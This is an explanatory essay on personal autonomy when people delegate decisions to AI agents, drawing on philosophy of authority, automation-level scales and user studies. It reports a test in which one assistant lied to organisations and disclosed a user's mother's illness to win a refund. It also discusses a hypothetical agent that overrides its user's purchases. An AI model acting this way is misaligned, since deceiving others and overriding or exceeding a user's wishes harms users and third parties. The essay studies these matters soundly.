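# Human autonomy when decisions are delegated to machines

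## What is handed over, and what autonomy means

Personal autonomy is a person's effective capacity to run their life by their own values and reasons. A person or institution delegates a decision to a machine when it lets the machine make a choice that a person would otherwise have made. Engineers have studied how to divide work between people and automatic systems since long before modern AI, at first for undersea vehicles, cockpits and control rooms. Philosophers bring much older arguments about authority, paternalism and consent to the subject. Banks and public agencies have automated decisions about other people for years, and in 2026 large technology companies began selling households tools to automate their own decisions.

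Take Ruth, who works full time and looks after some of her mother's affairs. A software agent (a program that takes a goal and carries out the steps towards it) buys her household goods, answers her email, renews her insurance and books medical appointments for her and her mother. Agents like this are already available. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported in December that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month, after previously requiring a $100 plan. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta has a rival agent called Muse, and the startup Instinct has another. Tan (2026), in *I Gave My Life Over to Meta’s A.I. Agent*, described living with Muse for two weeks with bank accounts and email connected. Muse ordered groceries and scheduled meetings. It also rang a dental insurer, supplied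 the member number, answered a security question and waited on hold before putting Tan through to a human representative.

### The steps of a decision

A decision has several parts, and Ruth can hand over some without the others. With her home insurance, somebody has to notice that there is a choice to make, because the policy is about to run out or the premium has jumped. Somebody then lists the insurers, ranks them, picks one, signs and pays. Months later, somebody may check whether it was a good pick.

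Products on sale already reach all of these steps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Without the agent, the user might never have known there was anything to decide. For listing, the same announcement describes dots that watch property websites for apartments within a budget. Ranking is harder to see from outside, but Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* that its agent will sell a person's car for more or lower a bill, and an agent must rank offers in some way to do either. For choosing, Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that an agent could in theory take a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say, and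 send the reply. Tan's call to the insurer is close to pure acting, because Tan had already decided to ring. According to Meta, Muse also adjusts a training plan as the rest of the user's life changes, so a machine can even review an earlier decision.

The early steps in this sequence determine which options are available in the later ones. If thirty firms would insure Ruth's house and the agent shows her four, she makes her own choice among the four, but the agent has already excluded the other twenty-six. If nobody notices the renewal date, the old policy may roll over without Ruth or the agent choosing anything. People tend to feel, though, that the line falls late in the sequence. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* puts it between letting an agent find a better internet deal and letting it sign the user up with a new provider, which is a sensible place for a warning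 because contracts are hard to undo.

### What autonomy requires

Carina Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, divides the usual definition of autonomy into two requirements. The first is authenticity, which means that a person's beliefs and values are their own and not the product of manipulation or another distorting influence. The second is agency, which means that the person can make choices, carry them out and take charge of the important parts of their life. Agency requires certain freedoms and some worthwhile options. A machine can strengthen or weaken either authenticity or agency. Prunkl's example of damage to authenticity is manipulative online content tailored to the individual, whereas a system that helps a doctor overcome a bias makes the resulting judgement more authentic.

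Engineers also call a system "autonomous" if it runs without a human operator's control, as a thermostat can, and this second meaning causes some confusion. Prunkl argues that this kind of autonomy resembles human autonomy at most superficially, because it involves none of the thinking by which people form beliefs and values.

Authenticity and agency describe what a person must have. They don't settle how much it matters who makes a given choice, so long as it turns out as the person would want. For that David Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, offers a second pair of ideas. (Enoch credits Brudney and Lantos with an earlier version, in a 2011 paper on medical ethics that used different terms.)

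Enoch uses an example to distinguish non-alienation from sovereignty. A man is deeply committed to a diet because he wants to stay healthy for the people he loves and the work he cares about. He is served a dessert and eats it. Nobody forced him, and he was in control throughout, but at this point his life doesn't fit his own deep commitments. Enoch calls the missing value non-alienation. Now suppose the man's son, who knows his father's weakness, takes the dessert away while his father protests. The father's life now fits his commitments better than it would have if he had eaten the dessert, but he no longer has the final word on whether to eat it. Enoch calls having the final word sovereignty.

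Put Ruth's agent in the son's place. In January she decides to keep alcohol out of the house, for reasons of health that she still endorses, and tells the agent. On a bad Friday in March she adds two bottles of wine to the grocery order. The agent removes them. She puts them back, and it removes them again. Her week goes the way her deeper commitments would have it go, so non-alienation gains, and her sovereignty over the shopping is gone. (Had she asked in January for exactly this treatment, the case would be harder, because the final say in March would conflict with a final say she had used earlier.)

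The opposite harm is harder to notice. Suppose Ruth has campaigned against coal mining for years. When her insurance is due for renewal, the agent ranks insurers by price and cover, and the top firm underwrites new coal mines. She approves it, though she could pick another firm on the screen with one tap. Her sovereignty is intact, at least by the standard Enoch applies to similar cases, which requires only that she could choose another option with very little effort. But her money now supports coal mining. She may never find out, and so never feel alienated, but non-alienation in Enoch's sense depends on how well her life fits her commitments, and the fit is poor whether or not she knows.

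Enoch thinks full autonomy also needs a connection between the two values. The example is a man who keeps kosher but weakens at the sight of bacon. A cafeteria owner, knowing that people pick the dishes at eye level, puts the bacon lower down, and the man takes something else. He could have had the bacon at no extra cost, so he keeps his sovereignty, and his lunch fits his commitments. But a good explanation of why he didn't take the bacon has to mention the owner. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke. A fully autonomous person lives by their commitments *because* they had the final say and used it. Enoch concedes that this "because" can't be purely causal, since every choice has countless causes, down to the temperature of the room.

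How far this applies to software is debatable. Enoch was writing about people who deliberately steer others. If Ruth told the agent to put the low-salt products first, any good explanation of what she buys includes that instruction, and the connection seems to remain. It looks weaker when a retailer or the agent's maker chooses the order without her knowledge.

Prunkl's authenticity and agency overlap with Enoch's non-alienation and sovereignty, but they are not the same. Authenticity depends on where a person's values came from, while non-alienation depends on whether the person's life fits the values they have, whatever their origin. Agency requires more than sovereignty does. Someone who has the final say over which insurer to use, but whose only option is a bad one, has sovereignty over that choice and very little agency.

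### One choice or a whole life, and whose life

The ideal of autonomy applies to whole lives and also, as Enoch notes, to periods of a life and single decisions. Autonomy comes in degrees at each of these scales. A claim that delegation reduces autonomy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale. Ruth has almost no autonomy over which dishwasher tablets arrive on Thursday, because she has no say in the choice, but it is hard to see that she has lost any autonomy over her life as a whole.

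Small choices can matter. Enoch describes someone who knows that their partner gives way more easily after a good dinner, and so waits until then to discuss holidays. Enoch sees a flaw even in a single such evening, and the flaw is unmistakable in a relationship where nearly every exchange works like that. Email could work the same way. An agent that decides which of Ruth's friends get a reply today and which get one next week makes a series of trivial choices. After three years, those choices may have considerably influenced who her friends are, without anyone having decided it.

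The second question is whose autonomy is at stake. Ruth is the delegator, the person who hands the decision over. Often she is also the affected person, the one whose life the decision changes. But when the agent books a scan for her mother, the affected person is her mother, who has to attend it.

Delegating a task to a machine can affect someone who delegated nothing, without anybody intending it. In *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), the testing company Vals AI asked six assistants to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had closed. Simulated recipients answered all their messages, so no real person was involved. One assistant, Fable 5.1, disclosed a mother's illness to five organisations and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. The user had delegated only the refund, and the information was about the mother, who had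 delegated nothing. This was one assistant of six in an artificial setting, so it doesn't show how often such things happen, but the same problem will recur wherever an agent has free access to a family's correspondence.

When an institution delegates a decision, the people affected are usually not the ones who chose to delegate it. A bank that automates its lending is the delegator, and the loan applicant is affected without having chosen the arrangement. Prunkl gives such loan decisions as a clear example of a system that can undermine autonomy, since a refusal may close off options that a person's plans depend on. This separation also complicates the principle that people should keep the power to decide which decisions to delegate, because, as Prunkl remarks, it is ambiguous which people the principle means. If it gives a right only to users, it protects Ruth and the bank, but extending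 it to her mother and the loan applicant would require quite different rules.

### Ten levels and four arrangements

How much of a decision a machine takes is a matter of degree too, and engineers have a standard ruler for it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale in 1978, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, and theirs is the version in common use. In paraphrase, with the arrangement to which each level belongs:

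| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No delegation |
| 2 | Sets out the full range of options | The machine advises |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | The machine advises |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The machine advises |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The machine acts after approval |
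| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The machine acts unless vetoed |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | The machine acts alone |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks | The machine acts alone |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | The machine acts alone |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The machine acts alone |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal for autonomy because it changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. Level 5 is a per-decision check, so nothing happens until the person approves that particular decision. If Ruth is asleep or busy, or has lost her phone, the decision doesn't go through. At level 6 she has a veto right, and the decision goes through unless she objects. She formally has the last word in both cases. Whether people make good use of either power is a question for experiments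 and field records.

Ruth can have all four arrangements at once. For medical appointments, the agent offers three clinics and times, and she picks one. It prepares her insurance renewal and waits for her approval. It sends routine email replies after ten minutes unless she stops them. It buys household goods without asking her first, then tells her what it bought.

Current products allow this kind of mixture. Meta says Muse checks with the person before it sends an email or makes a purchase, which is level 5 for those actions, and keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do. A second program, the Sentinel, must also approve whatever Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the person for permission when needed. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot can do on its own, with custom rules and a separate check before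 it acts. They can also pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. In the older engineering examples, a designer fixed the level for a trained operator, whereas customers set it themselves for each task in these products, probably in a few minutes on the first day.

The scale deals mainly with choosing and acting, which leaves gaps that matter for autonomy. Parasuraman and colleagues saw this and proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Under their scheme, Ruth's medical bookings get a low rating for selection, because she picks the clinic, and a high one for execution, because the agent makes the booking. The insurance renewal sits at level 5 on the original scale, yet the agent has already noticed the renewal, listed the options and ranked them before she approves one.

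The scale also doesn't record whether anyone can undo the action. If the shop takes returns, Ruth can reverse a purchase that the agent made at level 7, which gives her a kind of veto after the event. She can't take back an email that the agent sent at the same level. The human in all ten levels is the person operating the machine. Ruth's agent could manage all of her mother's appointments at level 5, with Ruth approving each one, and her mother might not be able to tell the arrangement from level 10.

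## How delegating decisions can reduce autonomy

Delegating a decision doesn't in itself make a person less autonomous. Prunkl argues for this with an example that doesn't involve machines. Sarah is busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose whatever he wants. He buys what he likes or, better, what he thinks she needs. Sarah wasn't forced to ask him and doesn't have to eat what he bought. As long as she acted voluntarily and with informed consent, she keeps her autonomy. Prunkl says this reasoning carries over to AI "almost seamlessly".

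Prunkl concludes that there is no inherent trade-off between how independently a system operates and how autonomous the people around it are. Particular systems, such as social media recommenders that keep people online for longer than they would approve of on reflection, can still do harm. But this harm comes from the system's design and use, and a recommender under constant human supervision could cause it too.

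Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, reached a similar position by comparing six sets of AI principles with the principles of medical ethics. Patients usually lose autonomy involuntarily, when they no longer have the mental capacity to decide, whereas people who adopt AI give up some decisions willingly. The group therefore located autonomy in the power to decide which decisions to take. Under its decide-to-delegate principle, people may cede a decision when there is an overriding reason, such as efficacy, but they must be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly the plane. The group adds that people need to know how the AI would act in their place to make an informed choice about who should decide.

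Together these arguments give three conditions: the person hands the decision over voluntarily, knows enough about what will happen to it, and can reverse the handover. Reversing the handover doesn't undo its results, such as the emails Ruth's agent has already sent.

Sarah's case meets the conditions easily, because John is a friend, the job is one trip to the shops, and she can check the bags. Ruth's agent, by contrast, acts every day for years and runs on software that a company can change.

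### Delegation without a real choice

Delegating a decision isn't voluntary if somebody else imposes it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioid painkillers may be addicted. The doctor officially makes the decision, but a doctor who prescribes more than the system recommends risks being labelled an overprescriber, and with that losing their medical licence or even being prosecuted. The system appears to be at level 4 of the ten-level scale, where the machine only makes a recommendation, but in practice the doctor has little control over the decision beyond signing off on it.

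The patient is in an even worse position. NarxCare screens a person's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet, but doesn't process the reason for a purchase. A patient with a sick dog can explain the purchase to the doctor, but the doctor has a strong personal incentive not to act on the explanation.

Lack of an alternative is harder to judge than a threat. Prunkl asks what we should say if Sarah really had no time and no choice but to turn to John. Everyone depends on electricity and on other people, so if autonomy meant independence, hardly anybody would have it. Prunkl answers that the dependence must be legitimate and morally defensible. This is surely right, but applying it requires a theory of legitimacy. It is useful to ask whether another party removed the alternative. If Ruth's surgery closed its phone line and took bookings only from software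 agents, she would still press the button that lets her agent book, but the surgery would have made that choice for her.

John Danaher, a philosopher who wrote about early assistants such as Siri, is less worried. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, he points out that nobody is legally or morally obliged to use them, and that people can judge for themselves whether an assistant has made them happier. He makes an exception for a health assistant that threatens its user with higher insurance premiums, which he considers coercion. But he deliberately discusses only personal use, not use by governments and businesses, so his argument applies to Ruth's groceries but not to the doctor or the patient. Even for personal use, it may not hold in the future. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) ask whether people who would rather live without the technology,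 perhaps for ecological reasons, really can.

### Lists and rankings

When Ruth's agent shows her four of thirty insurers, she has agreed to a shortlist without knowing what it leaves out. She delegated this choice voluntarily and can take it back, but she was poorly informed when she did so.

Danaher assesses this kind of filtering against the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomous choice. The person must have a rationale they can understand, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He thinks assistants can help with the range of options, because there are more books and films than anyone can sift through, though he concedes that the evidence on whether having many options paralyses people is mixed. He is also not very worried about the rationale, because someone who follows a recommendation they don't understand may still understand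 their reason for deferring to it.

Manipulation worries Danaher more. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined "hypernudging" for software that keeps rearranging a person's options, based on their past behaviour, to make them more likely to pick what the designer prefers. Danaher replies that this differs from nudging only in degree, and that no arrangement of options was ever neutral; the Church, for example, shaped the choices of ordinary Europeans for centuries. He also thinks that concentrating control in a few well-known companies makes it easier to hold somebody to account.

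The history is fair, but it doesn't show that Ruth has consented to this particular influence. A medieval villager at least knew that the Church wanted people at mass. If the company behind Ruth's agent earned a commission from the third insurer on the list, she couldn't tell from the screen. Laitinen and Sahlgren make roughly the same distinction. An open recommendation gives a person something to think about, whereas a hidden one can bypass their thinking. They propose that any steering should be something that can be openly declared when someone asks, and that people can know about and accept. It's a good test, although it depends on Ruth thinking to ask.

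A ranking can also serve a preference that Ruth would rather not have. Recommenders typically learn from what people click on, but Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. An agent that learned from Ruth's bad Friday in March and ignored her January decision to keep alcohol out of the house would put wine at the top of the list. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest controls that let people opt out of recommendations based on their past behavior.

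### Values that shift unnoticed

Suppose the agent's choices gradually change what Ruth cares about. Her original consent may have been fully informed, but she would now judge it by different standards and may see no reason to withdraw it. This undermines the informed condition first and then, in practice, the reversible one.

Buijsman and colleagues study autonomy within fields of skill, such as medicine or finance, and argue that a person can lose it in one field and keep it everywhere else. On their account, a radiologist governs her own work if she can make competent judgements in it and if the values she brings to it are authentically hers. Those values can change and remain authentic, but she must at least be able to become aware of the change, because only then can she judge whether it fits who she is.

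In an experiment by Jakesch and others (2023), people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased toward one answer. The posts tended to follow the model's bias, and so did the opinions people gave afterwards. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when the model supported their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), people who classified medical images with a biased assistant continued to make more errors than an unassisted group after they stopped using it. Those who trusted the assistant more made more errors.

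These are good reasons to worry, but they don't establish a lasting change in anybody's values. The image experiment included only one unaided task after the assistant was removed, and Buijsman and colleagues present the build-up over years as a hypothesis. The results also show that people didn't notice the bias, but the requirement was that they be able to notice it. The experimenter could have told the writers about the bias in one sentence, so the problem looks more fixable, at least where somebody knows what the bias is.

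Theorists disagree about how to describe this influence. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) compares three recent accounts. Shaw and Nave treat AI as a "System 3" that can supplement or replace a person's intuition and deliberation, and they call the result cognitive surrender. Branda looks at how AI shapes the way whole populations come to know things. The paper favours the third, "System 0".

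### Taking a decision back

Floridi and colleagues ask only that delegation remain overridable "in principle". But the pilot who switches off the autopilot also has years of training, a seat at the controls, and warning lights whose meaning she knows.

People need warning signs to know when to step in. They can see a crack in a shovel, and staff running an MRI scan can see that a patient has stopped holding their breath. AI systems mostly give no such signal, according to Buijsman and colleagues. They become less reliable on cases unlike their training data, but the user usually can't tell which cases those are. Buijsman and colleagues suggest automatic warnings for unusual cases, though evidence that these help is still lacking, and they prefer to give people and machines separate jobs. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read the scans independently,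 in place of the usual two radiologists, and a flag from either sent the patient for more tests. The clinic found more cancers with less work, and the radiologist still judged every scan herself.

Delegation is also hard to stop once a person depends on it. After three years, Ruth's agent has records of her mother's appointments and of which clinics have a lift. Ruth now spends the evenings it freed working longer hours. She can pause the agent in a second, but she would then have to take on a dozen jobs by Friday, some of which she may have forgotten how to do. Danaher accepts that leaving a network of such devices can have more drawbacks than benefits. He also doubts that it's always worth keeping up the ability to manage without them, since total disconnection is rare.

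That is sensible advice about saving effort, but it is a problem for Ruth's autonomy if her power to take decisions back is too hard for her to use. She has to be able to take them back without unreasonable difficulty, not just in principle, and that has to remain true over time, since a handover that was easy to reverse in the first week may be very hard to reverse in the third year.

### What people hand over in conversation

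So far the evidence has come from invented cases, professional settings and laboratory tasks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper treats a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentic, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning that the conversation could lead to one of these outcomes.

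To protect privacy, AI models did most of the reading. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, over 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's grade, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare, with Anthropic estimating severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The action category is the closest to delegation because it covers users who hand over value-laden decisions. Its severe cases are those in which users hand over many decisions across different parts of life. Distorted action looks less rare when moderate cases are included. Sharma and colleagues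 analysed 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted action, compared with 7,883 for value judgements and 7,200 for beliefs.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to reduce the user's autonomy in some way, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which accounted for some 40% of use. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and appeared to send them with little or no change. Some later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Signs that users had actually acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that they had actually adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%.

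Most of these users asked for what they got, and they tended to like it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that people had acted or judged against their own values. So a user's approval at the time is weak evidence of informed consent. The share of worrying conversations in the rated set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

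The study covers one company's chatbot and can't show what users did after closing the window, so the paper describes its figures for actual harm as probably too low. Its definition of disempowerment also doesn't include deference in itself. If Ruth let a machine decide everything and it decided in line with her values, she wouldn't appear in the figures. The study therefore tells us a good deal about non-alienation and authenticity but very little about sovereignty. Because it treats each conversation separately, it also can't detect a loss that builds up across hundreds of them.

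### Many harmless handovers

Suppose Ruth makes two hundred small recurring decisions a month outside work, and hands five more of them to her agent each month. She starts with household goods, then adds insurance quotes, routine email, her mother's check-ups, birthday presents and weekend plans. She chooses each handover freely, understands what the agent will do, and can cancel it without much trouble. Five fewer decisions in a month is hardly noticeable, but after three years she makes only twenty of the original two hundred herself.

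On a Monday in that third winter, Ruth eats what the agent ordered. On Tuesday she sees a physiotherapist, because the agent found a complaint about her back in an email and a gap in her calendar. On Thursday she has dinner with Priya, whose invitation the agent accepted. It turned down Owen's because the evening was full. On Saturday she takes her mother to an exhibition the agent picked. She enjoys all of this, but her only part in arranging it was tapping "approve" twice.

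Every handover met all three conditions, so it isn't obvious what, if anything, has gone wrong. Part of the answer is that Ruth gave informed consent to each handover, but nobody asked her about all of them together. When she handed over her email, she was still planning her own weekends, and she made the decision with that in mind. A regular review could fix this, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users periodically. If Ruth reviewed the whole list every January and agreed to it, she would have given informed consent to the combined handovers as well.

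Whether any loss would remain after that depends on what autonomy is. If it is a capacity, as in Prunkl's definition, Ruth keeps it for as long as she really could take the decisions back. Laitinen and Sahlgren think the capacity isn't enough. On their account, a person who is able to run their own life but doesn't do so lacks part of autonomy, so the total number of decisions Ruth delegates matters even if her consent is perfect. But they accept that a deliberate handover doesn't compromise autonomy if it makes room for more meaningful activities, so their judgment of Ruth's case would depend partly on what she did with the time.

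Counting decisions is also a crude way to measure autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow Charles Taylor's example that having to stop at red lights hardly reduces a person's autonomy, but restricting their religion does. A head of government may choose almost nothing about their meals and travel, yet nobody thinks they lack autonomy. If Ruth's remaining twenty decisions include where to live, whether to change jobs and how to look after her mother, she may well be running her own life. But small decisions can settle a large one, such as whether Ruth and Owen stay friends. Enoch's idea that a person should live by their commitments *because* they had the final say and used it helps explain the unease. Ruth's week fits her commitments, but mostly because of instructions she gave three years ago.

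Floridi and colleagues foresaw something like this when they warned that harms may accumulate and become entrenched as people delegate more functions. Sharma and colleagues describe a related process, in which a person acts on a distorted belief, ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and makes the next decision in those circumstances. Unlike that process, Ruth's case doesn't need a bad decision to start it, so it is harder to catch with a safeguard that checks one decision at a time.

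### Habits and machines

Ruth had bought the same dishwasher tablets for ten years before the agent took over, and she probably wasn't deciding anything. Danaher uses cases like this to answer critics such as Evan Selinger. Selinger holds that some messages to people we love are valuable because the sender is thinking of them at that moment, and that automating the messages destroys that value. Danaher replies that people also say "I love you" back to a partner without thinking. If software is at fault for bypassing conscious intention, then so is habit, yet we live happily with habit. He calls this the paradox of internal automaticity.

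Danaher considers three replies a critic could make. The critic could condemn thoughtless habits along with the machines, argue that people have more control over their habits than over a company's software, or favour habits because they have deeper biological and cultural roots. Danaher doubts the reply about control because outside forces also instil habits, such as automatic deference to social superiors, which benefits those superiors.

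Bauer and Dubljević (2020), in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, reject the comparison. They argue that a large amount of internal automaticity is good because it is essential to our sense of autonomy, and that the same isn't true of external automaticity. People approve of some of their habits on reflection, and others are justified by upbringing or evolution. A navigation assistant, by contrast, may be sending a trusting driver past a certain business to fulfil a contract.

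Danaher's point still holds against anyone who thinks a choice must be conscious to be autonomous. It also means the count in Ruth's case needs correcting. If 150 of her 200 monthly decisions were habits, as few as 30 of the 180 she handed over had ever been deliberate choices.

Habit and software aren't equivalent. Danaher is right that they can't be distinguished by whether outsiders shaped them, but they differ in who controls them afterwards. The company that runs Ruth's agent could change how it ranks products overnight, for every customer at once, and she might never know, whereas nobody can change her shopping habits that quickly. Consent to a standing delegation therefore goes out of date in a way that a habit doesn't.

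### What a system ought to be like

A machine can't respect anybody and has no duties, but Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that there is still a way it ought to be, just as a clock ought to show the time. To work out what an AI system ought to be like, they ask what a person in its position would owe to the people affected, and then assign the matching duties to designers, sellers, users and legislators. Their list implies that Ruth's agent shouldn't coerce, deceive or secretly steer her, override her view of what is best for her, or treat her as incapable of judging. It should also support her own judgement and discourage her from simply deferring to the agent.

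These requirements can conflict, and Laitinen and Sahlgren allow weightier reasons to override any of them. Suppose Ruth can't face choosing a care home for her mother and tells the agent to pick one. If it does, it encourages her to defer on one of the most important decisions in her life. If it refuses in order to protect her autonomy, it overrides her decision about who should decide, which the decide-to-delegate principle protects. The agent could instead suggest three homes, ask Ruth what her mother would mind most, and then choose if Ruth still wanted it to. That would respect Ruth's wishes about who decides, but her mother would still not have been consulted.

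## The argument that better decisions justify the loss

Ruth gives up some sovereignty when her agent takes over her insurance, but she may also get better insurance. If delegation usually works out like that, the loss may be worth it. People have long defended following doctors and obeying governments on similar grounds. Applied to machines, the argument runs:

1. A person has reasons to act in some ways and not others, such as their health, their money and their commitments. These reasons apply whatever anybody tells them to do.
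2. On some matters, the person would act better on those reasons by letting a machine decide than by deciding alone.
3. On some of those matters, acting well on the reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
4. If a matter meets the conditions in both 2 and 3, the person is justified in letting the machine decide it.
5. So people are justified in letting machines decide some matters, even at a cost to their sovereignty.

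Premise 2 depends on how good machines and people are at deciding, and premise 3 on what is valuable in a life.

### Raz's account of authority

Joseph Raz, whose conditions for autonomous choice Danaher used to assess AI assistants, developed the strongest version of this argument, though he had human authorities in mind, mainly states. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that a legitimate authority helps people do what they already had reason to do. This conception rests on three theses.

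Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member may have no opinion about inflatable slides, but she wants the club to run well, and the ban should serve that kind of interest. An agent would fail this test if it ranked insurers by the commission they pay, or if it ranked them by price and cover alone when Ruth also cared about coal mining.

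Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive should replace some of a person's own reasons for acting instead of being weighed against them. Suppose a member of the yacht club is deciding whether to bring a slide. Raz thinks she should let the ban replace considerations such as how much her children would enjoy it, because the board has already weighed these and she would otherwise count them twice. Placani compares this to a court ruling, after which the two sides can't argue the same case again. Raz calls the ban an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons, though the member can still think about the slide as much as she likes.

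Under the normal justification thesis, an authority normally deserves this treatment from a person who would act better on the reasons that apply to them by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. This test compares two ways of deciding over many cases, so an authority can pass it and still make mistakes. It also applies separately to each person and subject. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) discusses Raz's example of a pharmacologist who has no need to defer to the law about which drugs are safe, but should probably defer to it about other things.

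A machine can't hold a right to be obeyed, and Ruth's agent mostly acts for her instead of giving her orders. But the argument for delegation doesn't need the machine to have any rights. In a passage quoted by Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, Raz groups following an authority with taking advice and using technical devices, since in each case people use their own judgement to decide to rely on something else. The part of his account that applies to machines is the claim that Ruth can have good reason to treat a machine's decision as settled.

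### Where deciding for oneself comes first

Raz limited the theory with an independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only on matters where it is better to act well on one's reasons than to decide for oneself. Kirby explains that people partly create what is valuable in their own lives through their projects, commitments and relationships, so they sometimes have reason to make a choice themselves even if someone else would make it better.

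Suppose a matching service could choose a husband for Ruth, and the marriages it arranged were happier and lasted longer than those people chose for themselves. Ruth could accept this evidence and still have good reason to refuse. The argument therefore can't justify delegating every decision, however good machines become.

Raz doesn't list the matters that fall outside an authority's reach, and they may differ between people. Placani says that a club member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by letting the board decide, but the condition might fail for a member to whom that decision was an important exercise of autonomy. Placani also doubts that people can always tell which side of the line they are on, because a better result and a choice of one's own are such different goods. Ruth might be quite unable to say whether a better-planned weekend is worth more than one she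 planned. (Whether her choosing would be worth anything if both weekends were equally good is a separate question, and the next section takes it up.)

### The arithmetic of deference

The pre-emption thesis can sound servile because it rules out following the machine only when its advice seems right on reflection. Simple arithmetic shows why following it selectively can defeat the purpose of consulting it.

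Suppose Ruth and a machine each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bill contains an error. The machine gets 85 right and Ruth gets 70. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so Ruth does no worse on the questions the machine gets wrong. On average, the answers then divide like this:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth right | 59.5 | 10.5 | 70 |
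| Ruth wrong | 25.5 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Ruth and the machine disagree on 36 questions, and the machine is right on 25 or 26 of those. If Ruth overrides it whenever they disagree, the final answer is always her own, so she gets 70 right, the same as she would without the machine.

Each override gains a correct answer if Ruth is right and loses one if she is wrong, so overriding helps only in a group of cases where she is right more than half the time. Suppose that in eight of the 36 disagreements she has information the machine doesn't have, perhaps because she spoke to the plumber about the bill, and she is right in six of them. If she overrides only in those eight, the total rises from 85 to 89. If she could somehow override in every disagreement where she was right and in no others, it would rise to between 95 and 96.

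Always overriding the machine is still a bad idea if the errors aren't independent. The machine is right on 15 more questions than Ruth, so it must be right in 15 more of their disagreements than she is, however their errors overlap. But the overlap affects how much she can contribute. If Ruth also gets wrong every question the machine gets wrong, they disagree 15 times and she is wrong every time, so no override can help. If they never get the same question wrong, they disagree 45 times and she is right in 15 of them. So someone with information the machine lacks is more useful as a check than someone who reasons in the same way but less accurately.

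The count also weights all mistakes equally, but some are often worse than others, so Ruth can't decide whether to defer from accuracy alone. Missing an error on a £20 bill does less harm than refusing to pay a correct one and having the heating cut off. If her errors and the machine's are independent, always overriding it would work out as well as always deferring if its mistakes in the disagreements were nearly two and a half times as harmful as hers.

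### How good machine decisions are

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with mechanical rules long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In almost all of them, simple statistical formulas did about as well as trained professionals, or better. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, analysed 136 studies and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the professionals in 6% to 16%, while the two did about equally well in the rest.

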